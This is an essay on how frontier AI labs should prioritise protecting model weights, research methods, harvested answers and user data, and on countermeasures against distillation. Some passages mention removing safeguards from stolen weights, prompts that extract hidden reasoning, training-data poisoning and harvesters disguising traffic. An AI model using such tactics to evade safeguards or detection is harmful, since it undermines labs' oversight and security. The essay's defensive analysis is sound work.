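Unreleased weights come first because stealing them would save a rival the most months. Research methods and released weights are close, but methods rank second because a rival can already rent a released model but not the methods used to build it. Released weights are third, followed by harvested answers, expert tasks, the raw corpus and user records.

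This order ranks assets by the harm a successful theft would do. A lab's priorities also depend on how likely each theft is and how much a defence would help. Nobody has publicly confirmed a theft of a leading lab's current weights, while Anthropic has counted 190 million harvested exchanges. Suppose better detection cut a rival's yearly gain from harvesting from 2 months to 1.5. Unreleased weights are worth about 6.5 months to a rival, so spending the same money on protecting them would do as much good if it cut the yearly chance of their theft by 8 percentage points. There is no good evidence on whether either improvement is realistic, so a lab could reasonably work on preventing harvesting before it had finished securing its weights.

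### When the order changes

Whether weights or methods matter more depends partly on how far behind the rival is. If a rival needs two months to get a stolen model running, the stolen weights of a released model save it two months less than its usual lag. That is nothing for a rival two months behind and ten months for a rival a year behind. Six months of a lab's secret methods save 1.7 to 2.9 months. Weights and methods are therefore equally useful to a rival about four to five months behind, which is close to the average lag Epoch AI measured for open-weight models in 2026.

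| What the lab mainly fears | Protect first | Protect second |
|---|---|---|
| A rival two months behind | Unreleased weights | Research methods |
| A rival a year behind | All frontier weights | Research methods |
| A rival with few chips | All frontier weights | Answers and reasoning traces |
| A rival with as many chips as the leader | Research methods | Unreleased weights |
| Immediate misuse | All frontier weights | Post-training methods |
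| A race lasting many years | Research methods | Unreleased weights |
| AI-accelerated research | Unreleased weights | Research methods |
| Slow research | Unreleased weights | Answers and reasoning traces |

A rival with 1,000 H100s could run a stolen model, but a training run the size of DeepSeek-R1's would take those chips almost four months, so stolen methods would be much less useful to it than the model. If a rival has as many chips as the leader but is still seven months behind, its methods and data must account for the gap, and stealing all of the leader's could close it. Released weights would be worth five months to this rival at first, and less every month after that.

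Weights matter most for immediate misuse because anyone who has them can remove most of a model's safeguards (Google DeepMind, 2025). A thief also faces none of the legal and commercial pressure that encourages developers to be careful, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Some methods matter too because, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note, fine-tuning and prompting techniques are cheap to apply, so a small group could use stolen ones to strengthen a free model.

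Situational Awareness' *Lock Down the Labs* argues that in a long race, methods need the tightest security years before weights do, because labs are already developing the methods behind much more capable models, whose weights don't exist yet. The point about timing is sound, since today's weights will be obsolete in a few years. But the argument also depends on the secrets lasting that long, which is doubtful.

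AI-accelerated research raises the value of both weights and methods. If research slowed down instead, methods would fall in the ranking. For example, if methods improved by a factor of only 1.2 a year while compute kept growing fivefold, a whole year of secret methods would be worth 1.2 months under the conversion formula, which is near the bottom of the range for harvested answers.

### Other reasons to protect data

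User records would help a rival build frontier AI the least, but losing them could still be one of a lab's worst breaches because the harm falls on its customers. Spies can use personal details to find and pressure people. Business customers' prompts and files may contain trade secrets, which the lab has promised by contract to keep confidential.

Stolen data can also reveal a lab's plans, such as which skills it is ordering practice tasks for. In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, Miles Brundage lists product plans and customers' identities, along with weights and methods, among the things AI companies need to protect.

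Labs also need to protect their assets from sabotage. *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, warns that stolen methods can help an attacker plan better-informed sabotage against a company. Gekker and colleagues list data poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with training data, among the growing threats to AI systems. A corpus of public web pages is hardly worth stealing, but someone who could edit it might plant a flaw in every model trained on it. A lab can therefore allow fairly wide read access to such a corpus, provided it strictly limits who can change it.

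### What labs promise to protect

The best-known security standard for AI labs originally covered only model weights. RAND published it in 2024 with five levels, each meant to stop a stronger attacker than the last. Level 3 should stop criminal syndicates and disloyal employees. Level 4 should stop most ordinary operations by the leading state hacking agencies, and level 5 should stop most of their top-priority operations.

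In July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended the levels to research methods. They count new ways of cleaning and selecting data as methods, so the filtering recipe is covered. They leave out raw datasets, and neither RAND framework sets levels for expert-written tasks or user records. This coverage matches the ranking fairly well, at least for capability.

Labs' own commitments have been slower to include research methods. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists weights, training data and customer data as critical assets. Its most detailed controls protect unreleased weights and include encryption and a rule that several people must approve access. It doesn't name research methods, though its monitoring of staff for unusual activity would presumably help protect those too.

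Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also concentrates on weights. It recommends security at roughly RAND's level 4 once AI can replace a lab's whole research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress. But the recommendation is for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it can't commit to following it alone. Anthropic does plan to log all critical development work and use AI to search the logs for threats, including suspicious behaviour by insiders. This could catch someone copying methods. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* says the goal of security is to prevent theft, sabotage or manipulation of Anthropic's models.

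*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, assesses the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy to separate the company's own plans from its advice to the industry. GovAI thinks it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain promises it won't fulfil, but worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises.

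In April, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* raised the company's security standard for misuse risks to "Security Level 2+", which adds measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers to RAND's level 2. The new standard is still well below level 4.

Developers' security commitments vary widely. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's promise to restrict access to code and training environments as well as weights, but gives that developer 0% on one criterion because it set no measurable security thresholds. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some developers have made no public security commitments.

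The emphasis on weights makes sense in documents meant to prevent catastrophes, because a thief can misuse a stolen model immediately. Labs also have strong commercial reasons to guard their methods, whether or not they publicly promise to. Gaps in their public commitments on methods leave outsiders with little to check, but don't prove that the methods are badly protected.

### What it costs to protect methods

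Methods are harder to protect than weights. From RAND's security level 2 upwards, weights stay on servers, never on laptops. Researchers can't confine methods to servers, because they have to discuss, record and use them every day. The main answer from Brass-Gershovich and colleagues is compartmentalisation, in which each person learns only the methods their work requires.

The first two levels mostly involve ordinary good practice, such as encrypting laptops and sharing sensitive results only with the teams that need them. Level 3 adds formal document classification and staff monitoring. Level 4 restricts researchers' travel and requires them to report some personal relationships. Level 5 bans remote work on protected methods and includes living quarters on site. The experts RAND consulted mostly agreed that strong security is necessary and expensive, but disagreed about when it is worth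 it.

Brundage points out that when fewer people can see a research problem, fewer can help solve it, a loss that doesn't appear in a security budget. Suppose strict separation slowed a lab's research by 10%, and it lost 1.2 months' worth of discoveries a year. If a theft would give a rival six months' worth, the separation would be worthwhile only if it cut the yearly chance of theft by at least 20 percentage points. A lab might therefore apply level 3 to all its methods and reserve stricter rules for a few, such as the results of its largest experiments.

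### Copies held by suppliers

A lab's own security doesn't protect the copies of its tasks and rubrics that a supplier keeps. The Mercor breach showed that a lab can lose material this way. Toner told senators that much of the 4 terabytes taken could probably be used to train advanced models, but the inventory described earlier suggests the usable share is much smaller.

A lab could divide its orders among several suppliers so that one breach wouldn't expose all its priorities, but it would then have more companies to check. It could also require suppliers to delete finished work. Deletion would make faults harder to fix and stop suppliers from reselling the material, so the lab would probably have to pay a premium similar to the existing one for exclusive use.

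### Making answers harder to harvest

Securing servers does not stop harvesting, because the rival is a paying customer or uses someone else's account. The NSA, CISA and FBI advise labs to watch for new accounts that immediately run at full capacity and subscriptions with unusually heavy use. CNAS suggests combining these patterns with the content of prompts, the customer's identity and the origin of the traffic.

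Even a good detector of fraudulent accounts can flag many honest customers. Suppose a lab has 10 million honest customers and 25,000 fraudulent accounts, about as many as Anthropic attributed to Alibaba. A detector that flags 99% of the fraudulent accounts and only 0.5% of the honest ones would flag 24,750 fraudulent accounts and 50,000 honest ones, so about two-thirds of the flagged accounts would be honest. Resellers make detection harder by mixing harvesting with ordinary coding and translation requests.

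Labs could detect more campaigns by sharing what they see, because a campaign spread across several companies looks small to each of them. CNAS proposes a shared database of hashes, short codes computed from prompts, which would let companies find matching prompts without showing each other the text. Gekker and colleagues' experts ranked sharing information about threats and incidents second in importance and sixth in cost-effectiveness, making it one of the few measures near the top of both lists.

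The main obstacles to sharing information are legal and contractual. Toner reports that companies' lawyers advise limiting cooperation in case it breaks antitrust law, and CNAS says it is unsettled how far a federal privacy law allows providers to share customer records. Amazon promises its cloud customers that it won't show their prompts, or the answers they receive, to the companies that make the models. That promise protects honest businesses, but it may also prevent a developer from seeing harvesting through Amazon.

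The agencies also suggest subtly altering answers to suspected harvesters to make the answers less useful for training. This seems the riskiest proposal for users. A customer wrongly suspected of harvesting may never find out why the slightly worse code they received fails, whereas one whose account is wrongly blocked can complain. Academics would be at particular risk, because their experiments often involve thousands of similar prompts. A safety researcher could unknowingly publish results about a deliberately weakened model. Rivals may also notice the changes, since the agencies say harvesters already run quality checks to detect such defences.

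Hiding reasoning traces is less disruptive, and many developers already do it. It seems to make copying less useful, although reconstructed traces can recover some of the benefit. CNAS warns that carefully written prompts can still get models to reveal their reasoning. Hiding traces also makes mistakes harder to find, because users can't see how a model reached its answer, and it prevents outside researchers from studying the reasoning for signs of deception.

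A lab could also offer its best model only to verified customers, or launch it later. A rival needs access to the model to collect its answers, so each month of delay gives it a month less to do so. But the lab loses sales, and small companies and independent researchers would probably wait longest for access. Restricting release also makes the weights a more attractive target, because a rival can then use the model only by stealing them.

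Brundage thinks it is hard to defend against distillation without making the product less useful. Toner warns that policies aimed only at distillation could do more harm than good if they hurt American companies' products or take staff away from work on other threats, such as Chinese use of AI for cyberattacks. A reasonable lab would start with detection and hidden traces, share warnings as far as the law allows, and avoid secretly altering answers.

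Limiting Chinese developers' access to chips would probably slow them more than any of these measures. Smuggled and rented chips speed them up by about two to four months, compared with one to three for training on answers from closed models (distillation). Nathan Lambert doubts that distillation is crucial, which also supports this conclusion.

### Secrecy and safety information

A lab that guards its methods closely may also withhold information that the public needs. Toner told senators that companies must not use intellectual property as an excuse for withholding information that would help governments and the public understand AI's risks. She asked for safety test results, the goals that developers train models to follow, and their reasons for thinking their precautions are good enough. Very little of this would help a rival build a better model, whereas full datasets and training recipes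 would.

The exception is information about how much AI is speeding up AI research. Toner also wants companies to share this information, and Anthropic redacted some of it from METR's study. There are good reasons both to share it and to withhold it. The public has an interest in knowing whether AI progress is accelerating, but the details of how it is accelerating may save a competitor months of work.

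Independent audits are one way to handle such cases. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving auditors deep access to confidential material under strict conditions. A few members of the audit team might read the most sensitive items at the company's offices under a non-disclosure agreement. The auditors would publish their conclusions and give the full report to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators. Each auditor is one more person who could leak a secret, though Toner notes that spies can already try to steal the same information from the companies.
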